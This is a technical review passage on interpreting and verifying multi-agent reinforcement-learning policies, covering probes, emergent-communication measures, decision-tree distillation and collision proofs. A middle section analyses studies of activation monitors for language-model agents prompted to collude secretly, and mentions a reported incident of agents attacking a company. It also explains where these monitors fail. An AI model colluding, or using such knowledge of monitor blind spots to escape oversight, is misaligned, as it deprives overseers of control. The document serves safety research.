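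The experimenter has to continue the run because the effect on one decision may differ from the effect on the encounter. In the earlier example of two waiting robots, suppose the edit reduces the north robot's probability of choosing Go from 0.1 to 0.05 per tick. This halves the collision risk on each tick from 1% to 0.5%, but the robots spend longer waiting, which gives them more chances to collide. The new risk per encounter, p, satisfies p = 0.005 + 0.855p, so it is about 3.4%, only about a third lower than the original 5.3%. If a control edit leaves the risk at 5.3%, the experimenter has evidence that the probed information affects the interaction.

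A null result is harder to interpret because the network may store the same information elsewhere or in a form that the linear edit doesn't reach. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removing the probed directions did little, although intervening on the full internal state had much larger effects.

The table separates what experiments have shown in settings with several agents from what Poupart and colleagues propose.

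| Tool | Demonstrated | Proposed | Needed for a claim about interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Influences on how prey turn (Mi and colleagues) | Comparing what different agents perceive | The other agents' reactions when the input changes |
| Linear probes | Partner speeds (Mon-Williams and colleagues) and opponents' cards (*IRumAI*) | Tracking what each agent learns during training | A public-information baseline and an edit to the probed information |
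| Activation patching | – | Decoding learned messages by intervention | A joint rerun with control patches |
| Steering | Drone formations (Das and colleagues) | Making swarms more cooperative | Control edits and outcomes for the whole team |
| Sparse autoencoders | Editable features in a policy shared by drones (Das and colleagues) | Grouping agents with similar roles | Evidence that a feature represents the partner and affects behaviour |
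| Circuit analysis | – | Isolating the action-choosing part of a shared network | Effects traced through the environment into the other network |

### Policies designed to be readable

Engineers can avoid some of this work by training a network to predict concepts that people chose in advance. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) does this for teams, with concepts such as another agent's orientation or the position of a flag. The experimenter knows where each concept is in the network and can change its predicted value without first fitting a probe.

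In a game between a red and a blue team, the experimenters used such changes to infer the agents' roles. One red agent depended mainly on its own team's flag and one opponent, so it was probably a defender. Another did worse when they altered the position of either flag or the orientation of any other agent, which suggested it was an attacker. Unlike a probe alone, these interventions provide evidence about what information the policies use.

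This readability can make the team perform worse. As the experimenters gave concept prediction more weight in training, it began to outweigh the reward and the team's behaviour broke down. A list of concepts also can't include an interaction that nobody anticipated, and Poupart and colleagues object that rigid designs often reduce performance and miss emergent behaviour.

Built-in concepts are more attractive when engineers already know the hazard. At the crossing, they could train each network to predict whether another robot is in the other lane and make its choice of Go or Wait depend on that prediction. The simulator tracks both robots' positions, so the engineers could measure how often a prediction is wrong in fog, and how often both networks' predictions are wrong at once.

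## What do messages and internal states reveal about coordination between agents?

In MARL, a designer can give agents a communication channel through which each sends a message, such as one symbol from a fixed list, that the others observe at the next step. The symbols have no meaning before training. If the crossing robots had such a channel, training might lead the north robot to send symbol 1 before it Goes and symbol 2 before it Waits. The east robot may still be ignoring every symbol, so finding this pattern in the logs would not show that the robots agree on who crosses first.

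### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separated two properties that earlier work often ran together. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour. Most of the measures in use at the time covered only signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

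SC = Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>m</sub> p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

SC is zero if the message carries no information about the sender's action. If the north robot chooses Go half the time and always sends the matching symbol before acting, SC is log 2 (about 0.69), the highest possible value for two actions. It would still be 0.69 if the east robot's receiver were broken.

Lowe and colleagues produced this situation in an experiment. Two agents played games in which each picked an action and a table gave the payoffs. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them and exchanged symbols before acting. With two actions and four symbols, normally trained agents reached a speaker consistency of 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery, so nothing an agent sent could affect its partner. These agents reached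 a speaker consistency of 0.198, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first result.

The correlation came from the design of the networks, in which each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action each one called for, and the messages reflected that separation even when the experimenters never trained the message output (0.171). With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028. The messages were also of little use to the receivers, because the payoffs were enough to predict most of what the partner would do. A network trained to predict the partner's action did about as well without the message as with it.

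### Replacing a message

To test for listening, an experimenter can change the message and nothing else. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication (CIC), which for a single step works like this:

1. Fix a situation, including everything the receiver observes apart from the message.
2. Give the receiver each possible message in turn and record its action probabilities.
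3. Weight each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that situation.
4. Compute the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action, then average over many situations.

Suppose the north robot sends two symbols equally often, and the east robot chooses Go with probability 0.1 after one and 0.5 after the other. The mutual information between the symbol and the east robot's action is about 0.10 nats. If the east robot chooses Go with probability 0.3 after either symbol, the mutual information is zero. When there are only a few symbols, this test takes little computation, and a model checker has a finite set of messages to cover.

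The relationship between messages and the receiver's actions has to be measured within each situation before averaging across situations. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools all the situations before comparing messages with actions. Suppose the sender truthfully announces action 1. The receiver's best reply may be action 1 in half of the games and action 2 in the rest, so the message and the reply look unrelated over all the games, even though the receiver relies on the message.

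In the payoff games, CIC confirmed that the agents barely listened. It was within 2% of its no-effect value in 89.3% of 1,000 test games with two actions, and in 99.9% with eight actions. The no-effect value in the two-action games was 1.386, not zero, whereas *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) treats a CIC of 1.0 as a sign that its listener is extremely sensitive to messages. A CIC figure therefore means little unless the paper also gives the value for a message that has no effect.

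Cutting the channel to test whether agents use it has the same fault as removing a robot from a trained team. A network may fail because an empty message is unfamiliar, even if the usual messages contain nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues warn of this, although their formal definition of positive listening compares a real message with an all-zero one. CIC avoids the problem by using messages that the sender might send. If a team trained with a channel earns more reward than a team trained without one, that does show the channel is useful. However, a team that communicates may earn no more than one that has learned a fixed convention, such as "north always goes first".

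Researchers have since measured and defined listening in other ways. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. In a predator-prey game with four agents, the predictions generally improved with more bandwidth or a larger vocabulary. But this method doesn't test whether replacing the messages would change the agent's actions. Like the probe at the traffic light, the classifier can succeed because the messages and actions share a cause, even if the agent ignores its messages.

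*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, uses a looser definition that counts an agent as listening even if it disregards a message after processing it. Under that definition, the receiver's actions can't establish whether it is listening, so an experimenter has to look inside its network.

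Single-step CIC also misses delayed effects. If the east robot remembers a symbol and acts on it three ticks later, the experimenter has to replace the message and run the rest of the encounter to detect the effect. Even then, the test shows that the symbol matters, but not what it means. Poupart and colleagues suggest comparing agents' internal representations to find messages with similar meanings, but they don't test the idea. A single dictionary of symbol meanings may not be enough either, because *Emergent Language* describes agents that use a symbol one way when sending and another when receiving.

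### Probes on a group of language models

An investigator may also have too many messages to test one by one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an incident in which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A monitor that reads activations could in principle pick out the groups worth investigating.

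Two studies from 2026 test such monitors on language-model agents that collude, meaning they secretly work together towards an outcome their operator hasn't approved. The agents in each group were copies of an existing model and weren't trained together by reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, some of them colluded because they were prompted to.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, wrote 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. Two members receive a secret instruction to favour the patient with the weaker medical case, and they confer in private before the public discussion. In a matching control run, all four members are honest.

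The experimenters trained a linear probe to separate colluding from honest agents by their activations, which gives each agent a score. They then tried five ways of turning four agents' data into one number for the group:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the variance, range and mean of the scores, together with the Deception Split, into a small classifier.
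- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their activations into one long list and trains a classifier on a compressed version.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

The two rules can give different results. If the scores are 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 and 0.0, Peak Suspicion gives 3.0 and Deception Split gives 2.8. If only one agent stands out, with scores of 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, Peak Suspicion still gives 3.0, but Deception Split falls to 1.55. Which rule is better depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's score reacts. Rose and colleagues derive both rules from likelihood-ratio tests, assuming that the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, which they acknowledge won't hold in general. They know of no test that is best in every case.

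The study reports its results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. After training the probes on the committees, the experimenters tested them on six other kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, and on a blackjack game with two covert partners. The ranges below cover the five methods.

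| Model | Committees | Other work | Blackjack | Best method on other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 | Deception Split |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 | Asymmetry Probe |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 | Asymmetry Probe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 | Activation Alignment |

Activation Alignment was the best method on other work for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for the other three models, so an operator couldn't safely pick a method in advance. GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion runs in only three of the six kinds of work. With eight Qwen3-32B agents instead of four, AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.74 on other work but stayed near 1 on blackjack.

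A method with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when false alarms must be rare. When Rose and colleagues set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% of control runs, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion runs in the other kinds of work. That figure is uncertain because there were only 36 control runs.

The experiments don't establish that communication caused the collusion. The study's first definition of collusion requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without some message. Rose and colleagues then drop this condition because testing it requires reruns with messages removed, and they rely instead on a correlation between communication and harmful actions. They say they could run this test on the committees and plan to do so.

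### Collusion or an instruction to collude?

Every colluding agent in these experiments had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues gave all four agents the same final prompt, but the secret instruction was still in the colluders' context. They also checked that a probe couldn't separate two random halves of the honest agents. That check rules out some errors in the data, but it can't rule out a probe that detects the instruction, since neither half had received it.

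Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added the missing comparison, reusing the committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B and groups of three to eight agents. In some discussions, agents received the same instruction to collude, plus a sentence saying they had declined, and they refused in the private channel. In other discussions, agents coordinated honestly in private or argued openly for the same option.

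Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe using Rose and colleagues' method, but it couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that looks for activations unlike those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The experimenters then trained a stronger probe that treated refusers as innocent. Before the vote, it detected 86% of collusion attempts with 1% false alarms, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained the extra sentence about declining. When the experimenters removed the instruction, the extra sentence and the private messages from the context, AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On a code-review task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction accounted for much of the signal there but less than in the main test. Part of the drop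 may have occurred because removing this text made the inputs unlike those the probe was trained on.

Mohsin and Rahman describe this as one of three pitfalls. Another is scoring a discussion after the vote. An attempt counts as successful only if every colluder votes for the target option, so a rule that flags any vote for that option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations. The rule can't be applied before the vote. Two language models that judged the transcripts dropped from 0.97 to 0.67 when scoring was moved from after the vote to before it.

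The public text contained little evidence of collusion, so the probe's large lead over monitors that see only that text doesn't show that they are bad at analyzing it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even when Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier every agent's public position in every round, it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

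A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883. When it had to separate colluders from refusers, its AUROC was 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### The signal that remained

To test whether activations contain an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It still reached 0.73 on agents instructed to collude or refuse, with the instruction removed, compared with 0.61 for the stronger probe above. When used as an alarm, the best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts with 1% false alarms, and more training examples didn't help. Most of its worst false alarms came from agents that had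 coordinated honestly, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement.

In another test, where no prompt mentioned collusion, the experimenters fine-tuned one copy of the model on recorded replies from colluders and another on replies from honest coordinators. The stronger probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original threshold, it also flagged 21% of groups with the copy trained on honest replies. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to the style of the colluders' replies rather than to a goal of colluding.

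Mohsin and Rahman also intervened on the activations. When they erased the probe's direction while the colluders wrote, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. When they erased a random direction instead, the share was 43%. This is evidence that the model uses some of what the probe detects. Adding the direction to refusers wasn't enough to make them collude.

Both studies had weak results when detecting collusion that nobody had requested. In the setting they used, two agents review each other's work but can't send enough text to check it properly, and sometimes approve it anyway. In Rose and colleagues' runs, three of the five detection methods performed at chance and the best scored 0.728. Only 2 of the 229 rounds with such approvals contained an explicit statement of coordination, and they can't rule out that the agents approved the work out of poor judgement rather than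 collusion. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on an existing set of runs from the same kind of setting, while a classifier that counts words scored 0.89 because those agents discussed the collusion openly.

### Applying the controls to MARL

These results don't show that policies trained together by reinforcement learning contain a detectable sign of coordination. MARL policies usually have no written instruction for a probe to find, because reward shapes their behaviour by changing their weights. The fine-tuned copies are more like MARL policies, but they learned by imitating recorded replies. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies language models trained by MARL but doesn't probe their activations.

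The controls are easier to transfer. Suppose an engineer wants a probe that detects when the north robot has agreed with the east robot to go first. Comparing a jointly trained robot with a separately trained one would repeat the instruction problem, because the probe could detect any difference left by training. Reading the robot's memory after the crossing would give the probe access to the outcome. A better test would compare encounters in which the same trained robot received the same message but made different choices. Its memory would be recorded before either robot moved. The engineer should also check how well the robots' positions and waiting times alone predict the choice. To find out whether the message produced the agreement, the engineer would still have to replace the message and rerun the encounter.

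## Can simpler copies of the policies be verified in their place?

Probes and reruns can show what a network responds to, but they do not make it easier to verify. Distillation avoids this difficulty by building a simpler imitation of the network, usually a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs to choose an action. A small tree for the north robot might test whether the camera shows another robot, then whether that robot is less than two metres away. Each path through the tree is a rule with explicit limits, which a solver can handle much more easily than layers of neurons.

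Engineers can install the tree on the robot, so that a proof about the tree covers the policy in use. If they keep the network instead, the proof is useful only if the tree and the network behave alike.

### Copying one policy

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the method on which most later work builds. It copies a single agent's network and needs an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then obeys the network. One round works like this:

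1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from these data, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on that set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. Running the trees matters because a small mistake can lead a tree into states the network never visits, and recordings of the network alone wouldn't show what to do there.

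The weight of a state in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected reward if the network chooses the action, and the second term is the expected reward after the worst action. The north robot's weight is close to zero on an empty road and large at the entrance to the crossing when the east robot is approaching.

Bastani and colleagues prove that judging copies by how often they agree with the original policy can favour the worse copy. In their example, an agent has T steps in a corridor, and the best policy walks left, then steps down at one place to collect T points. With T = 30, a copy that always walks left agrees with the best policy at 29 of 30 steps but earns nothing, because it never steps down. A copy that always walks right agrees at only one step but collects a different reward, worth more than 29 points, at the right end. VIPER's weighting also keeps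 trees small. In the video game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while a version trained on agreement alone needed 7,967.

For a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node decision tree never loses. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. They then proved that either adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixes the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

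Bastani and colleagues note that the original network didn't have the tree's fault, but they couldn't know whether it had others. This didn't matter for their purpose, since they wanted to verify the tree. But an engineer who had kept the network would have repaired a fault it didn't have, and would still have no proof that the network never loses.

### Why accurate trees can fail together

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams. Its simpler algorithm, IVIPER, trains a tree for one agent at a time while the other agents keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with networks, although its partners will be trees once every agent has been converted.

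Suppose that in 2% of encounters the two robots reach the crossing at the same moment. Both networks then choose Wait for a tick, after which north goes first. A tree too small to represent this rare case chooses Go. If only one robot uses a tree, the other robot's network chooses Wait and they don't collide. If both robots use trees, both choose Go and they collide in 2% of encounters, even though each tree matched its network in the other 98% and passed every test with a network as its partner.

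MAVIPER trains the trees together and collects its data by running all of them at once. It adds one level to each tree in turn. Before adding a level, it predicts what every teammate's finished tree will do in each recorded situation, and discards situations in which too few of the trees would copy their networks correctly. It does this because one agent's correct action may bring little benefit if its teammates choose wrongly.

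Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in a game where two defenders must cover two targets to keep an adversary from reaching the real one. IVIPER's defenders both relied mostly on inputs about the real target, whereas MAVIPER's defenders usually attended to one target each. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%.

Joint training doesn't always help, however. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithms on two simulated road networks in which each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction. MAVIPER's trees produced the longest average queues in both, although the confidence intervals overlapped with IVIPER's. The paper also introduces HYDRAVIPER, which trains each tree separately but on shared data that favours situations where the team's worst joint action would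 lose a lot of reward. In a navigation task, it performed about as well as MAVIPER in 206 seconds of computation instead of 21,189, though neither matched the original neural networks.

On the larger road network, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced an average queue of 19.8, compared with 23.0 for the neural networks they imitated. The trees are therefore good replacements, but because a tree can outperform a neural network by choosing different actions, its good performance is only weak evidence that a proof about the tree would also hold for the neural network.

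### Simplifying the environment first

An earlier method, from *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021), verifies a simplified plan before the networks learn anything. The paper uses a game in which three robots collect flags in a building with security cameras. The full model of the game has about 820 million states. A program merges these states into a smaller abstract model, in which an action can be a sequence of moves, such as going from a hall to a room. The paper proves that both models satisfy the same formulas in a fragment of PCTL that excludes formulas with time limits.

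El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint plans in the abstract model and checked them with Storm. Only one met all the requirements, including that the cameras have at most a 30% chance of catching certain robots. The robots then trained their networks within this plan, using a shield that blocked any action that would break it. Without the shield, at least one robot broke the plan in 61% of training episodes.

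The abstract model assumed the highest detection probabilities, so its risk estimates were conservative. It estimated a 29.7% chance that one robot would be caught, and the trained robot was caught in 11.8% of test runs. But El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off for these tests, so nothing forced the networks to follow the verified plan. The evidence that they do follow it comes from simulation.

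### Trees for a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) goes furthest in using trees as evidence about a team's networks. Its drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 by 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 symbols to the drones within eight cells. The networks are recurrent, which rules out Gross and Spieker's method of querying a memoryless network in every reachable state.

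A tree trained on the drones' raw observations, each a list of 14 numbers, chose the same action as the network in only 78.2% of tested cases. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features that are easier for a tree to use. Agreement rose to 89.4% after they added positions and distances, 94.7% after messages, and 97.9% after features about the task. They measured agreement on 20,000 decisions kept out of training. Each tree has about 1,800 questions and comes from a standard algorithm that minimises the number of disagreements with the network, without VIPER's extra weight on serious mistakes.

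The symbols helped too. For two other kinds of policy, whose messages are lists of real numbers, fidelity was only 84.7% and 86.3%.

PRISM needs a finite model, so the next program rewrites every question in the tree using whole-number variables. For example, "Is the distance at most 3.5?" becomes "Is the squared distance at most 12?" A lookup table replaces the part of the network that sets how much attention each message gets, and matches it in 96.2% of cases. To account for imperfect copying, the model also includes random errors. If a path through the tree gave the network's action in 94% of held-out cases, the modelled drone takes that action with probability 0.94 and a random other action the rest of the time.

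Farooq and Iqbal avoid a joint model of all the drones by checking collisions one pair at a time and adding up the results. Checking a five-drone team took 52 minutes, and checking a seven-drone team took 3 hours and 46 minutes. They also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The table compares some of the results for five drones.

| Property | Requirement | Trees, model checking | Networks, simulation |
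|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation always kept | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

In total, the trees satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The two they failed were that all targets are captured and that drones take on different roles.

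Some of these results contradict the paper's definitions. One property reported as satisfied requires a probability of at least 70% that the drones capture at least three targets within the 200-step episode. There are only three targets, so this is the same event as capturing all of them within 200 steps, but the paper reports a probability of 43.8% for that.

The result for connectivity has a similar problem. Farooq and Iqbal report a 94.3% probability that the five drones stay connected throughout an episode, and place the drones uniformly at random at the start. Two drones placed this way are within eight cells of each other only about 34% of the time. A given drone therefore starts out of range of all four others with a probability of at least 0.66<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.19, so the team can be connected at the start in at most 81% of episodes. Either the starting positions or the property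 must differ from the description. The reported simulation results don't include connectivity, so they can't be used to determine which.

### From the trees back to the networks

Farooq and Iqbal state a bound that connects the two sets of policies. If the trees violate a safety property with probability p̂, the probability p for the networks satisfies

p ≤ p̂ + Hε

If a tree and a network start in the same situation and never disagree, they produce the same run. If the probability of a disagreement at each step is ε, the chance of at least one disagreement in an episode of H steps is at most Hε. In the worst case, every run with a disagreement ends in a collision.

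With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the drones' collision probability, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. When the trees collide with probability 0.3%, the bound guarantees that the networks stay under the 1% limit only if Hε is at most 0.007. That requires an ε of about 0.000035, or one disagreement in roughly 28,600 decisions.

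It would also be hard to show that ε is this small. If a tree matched its network in all 20,000 held-out decisions, the 95% upper limit on ε would still be about 0.00015, which is four times too high. Reaching the required limit would take about 86,000 decisions with no disagreements. Larger trees are still far from that level of agreement, since increasing the depth from 15 to 20 levels raised fidelity only from 97.9% to 98.3%.

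For a team, the bound needs another factor. Farooq and Iqbal measure fidelity separately for each agent, but a joint run changes as soon as any one of the N agents chooses differently. The probability of that at a given step can be as high as Nε, so the bound becomes

p ≤ p̂ + NHε

For five drones, the second term is then 21 instead of 4.2, and the required ε falls to 0.000007, or one disagreement in about 143,000 decisions. The factor N is unnecessary only if ε already counts every step at which any drone disagrees with its tree.

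These bounds are very pessimistic because most disagreements are probably harmless. Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of disagreements happened when another drone was within two cells, and suggest that this is why the collision figures match so well. But they don't report how often drones are that close, which we need to know to interpret the 7%. Suppose drones are that close in 1% of all decisions. The tree disagrees with the policy in 2.1% of decisions, and 7% of those is about 0.15% of all decisions, so the tree would be wrong in about 15% of the situations where a collision is most likely.

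### Adding up the pairs

A collision always involves two drones, so the team has a collision exactly when some pair does. The union bound limits the probability of this:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> P(drones i and j collide)

The sum has 10 terms for five drones and 21 for seven. It remains valid if collisions are correlated, for example because one crowded area causes several of them, although it then counts some runs more than once. For three drones, Farooq and Iqbal could also check the joint model, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the sum. The sum becomes less useful as teams grow. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a risk of 0.03% per pair adds up to 1.35%, which is over the limit.

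The bound holds only if the probability for each pair is correct, and that probability also depends on the other drones. A third drone can send messages to the pair or occupy a target they would otherwise approach. Farooq and Iqbal represent the other drones as random processes. They sort situations from 1,000 recorded runs into 48 types by a drone's region of the grid, its number of neighbours and its distance from them, then estimate how drones move in each type.

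Modelling a third drone's interference as random can hide coordination that matters. Suppose the drone gets in the way in 1% of situations of one type, always when the pair has no other way to avoid a collision. The model makes it get in the way at random 1% of the time, usually when the pair has room to manoeuvre, and so underestimates the risk. The pairwise results are therefore estimates, and adding them up doesn't give a proven bound for the trees, let alone for the networks.

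Farooq and Iqbal try to allow for errors in the estimates. When they used only half of the recorded runs, the collision result changed by 0.08 percentage points. They take this as the largest possible error for each pair of drones and multiply it by 21 pairs to get 1.68 points for seven drones. This error alone is above 1%, and adding the 0.41% that they computed for seven drones gives a total of 2.09%, yet they describe the total as "well below the 1% safety threshold". The total for five drones also exceeds the threshold, since ten pairs add 0.8 points to 0.3%, giving 1.1%.

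The 0.08 points seem to be a change in the whole team's result, so multiplying them by the number of pairs may count the same error many times. Adding them only once would give a more favourable figure of 0.49% for seven drones. But the true error could be larger, because halving the data once shows only how much the result changed in that test.

### What the trees add to simulation

The link between the trees and the networks thus depends on the simulation, in which the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. This result alone is strong evidence that the networks' collision probability is below 1% for the simulated starting positions. Because it doesn't rely on trees, pairs or a model of the neighbours, an engineer could skip the model checking for this one question.

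One reason to build the trees anyway is that people can inspect their rules. The most common question in the drones' trees, at 18% of the total, is about the distance to the nearest target. But nobody can follow all 1,800 questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, whose deep trees always give a rule for an action but are too large for a person to work through. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 questions that lead to collision-prone decisions. An auditor could read those but would then have to check whether the network follows the same rule.

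Finding counterexamples is a better reason to verify the trees. A model checker can help an engineer find a sequence of events in which drones controlled by the trees collide. The engineer can then run the real networks from the same starting situation in the simulator. If the drones collide again, the fault is real, even if the trees are crude copies. If they don't, the test has taken only a few minutes. Farooq and Iqbal don't report such a test for collisions, but they did use the trees to help explain why the drones failed to settle into distinct roles. The trees' choices depended mostly on which target was nearest and how many drones were in range.

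Model checking also covers collisions too rare to show up in 10,000 simulated episodes. This is the strongest general argument for exhaustive checking, but it is weak for these drones, because a 2.1% copying error and estimated neighbours can easily hide a risk of one in 100,000. It is also unclear which states the check covered. The paper reports about 160,000 reachable states for each pair, but two drones on this grid already have 160,000 combinations of positions. The model is also supposed to track time, messages and captured targets, so the number should be far higher.

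All three arguments become stronger if the decision trees control the drones, as Bastani and colleagues and Milani and colleagues intended for theirs. The copying error then no longer matters, because the proof doesn't need to apply to the networks. By the paper's estimates, the drones would capture all the targets about four percentage points less often. Engineers would also have to make sure the trees use only what a drone can observe. A drone detects targets within two cells, but the trees' features include the distance to the nearest target, which Farooq and Iqbal compute from the positions in the model.

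### Intervals instead of estimates

Farooq and Iqbal propose making the neighbour models more cautious by replacing the single estimated probability of each move with an interval that probably includes the true value. PRISM would then compute the highest collision probability possible within those intervals. Farooq and Iqbal expect the intervals to be 0.03 to 0.05 wide, and estimate that using them would raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8% and make the check two to three times slower.

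Those widths are too narrow for the amount of data. The median type of situation has 87 samples, and the plan is to use 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions. With 87 samples, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.06 for a move that never occurred, and is about 0.28 wide for a move that occurred half the time. The resulting collision bound could therefore be well above 0.8%, which is only 0.2 percentage points from the limit.

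Each interval also has a 1% chance of missing the true value. Recorded runs covered 44 of the 48 types of situation. If each type had one independent interval, all 44 intervals would be correct only about 64% of the time, and each type needs several because a drone has several possible moves. Engineers could correct for this, but only with wider intervals or more data. More data would not fix a type that groups situations in which a neighbour behaves differently.

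Farooq and Iqbal also suggest contracts, which might require a drone to send a warning with a probability of at least 0.9 whenever another drone is within three cells. Contracts could describe the neighbours more precisely than 48 types of situation. But neither contracts nor intervals for the neighbours would reduce the 2.1% of decisions in which a tree and its network disagree.

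## Can neural policies be proved not to collide without simplifying them?

Proving that the networks themselves avoid collisions removes the error introduced by copying them into trees. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal verified disagreed with the drones' networks in 2.1% of decisions. Direct proofs are possible for small networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit with input z outputs max(z, 0), so it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. A solver can therefore treat the whole network as a set of linear equations with an on-off choice for each ReLU unit.

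### Two ways around an obstacle

Forward reachability, which computes where the robots can be at each step, can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Dong and colleagues show this with a robot that steers around a stationary one. In simulation, the moving robot never hits the stationary one, and it passes on the left or the right depending on where it starts.

Suppose that, at some step, the moving robot could be 1.2 to 1.6 units to either the left or the right of the obstacle's centre. The analysis encloses all these positions in one convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Because the set includes positions on both sides, it also covers the obstacle between them, so the analysis reports a possible collision.

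Splitting the starting region into smaller pieces can help, because most pieces then lead to only one route. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of robots. Cutting each coordinate's range into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces for two robots on a plane and 10<sup>20</sup> for ten robots.

Backward reachability avoids the problem by finding the states that lead into the obstacle at the next step. If the policy is safe, the only such states are already inside the obstacle, so the analysis never has to enclose the two routes around it in one shape. Rober, Everett and How developed this approach for a single robot in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022). A network generally can't be run in reverse, so they first bound the commands it can give, then use linear programs to find the states from which those commands could send the robot into the obstacle.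 Their method certified a ground robot in a case where forward analysis failed.

### Working backwards from a collision

When both robots move, they could collide almost anywhere, so a map of the absolute positions that precede a collision would cover practically the whole area. Dong and colleagues' method, ReBAR (Relative Backward Reachability), uses relative positions instead. If robot 1 is at (5, 7) and robot 2 is at (7, 5), the relative position p is (2, −2), and it stays the same if both robots are shifted by the same amount.

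The method works like this:

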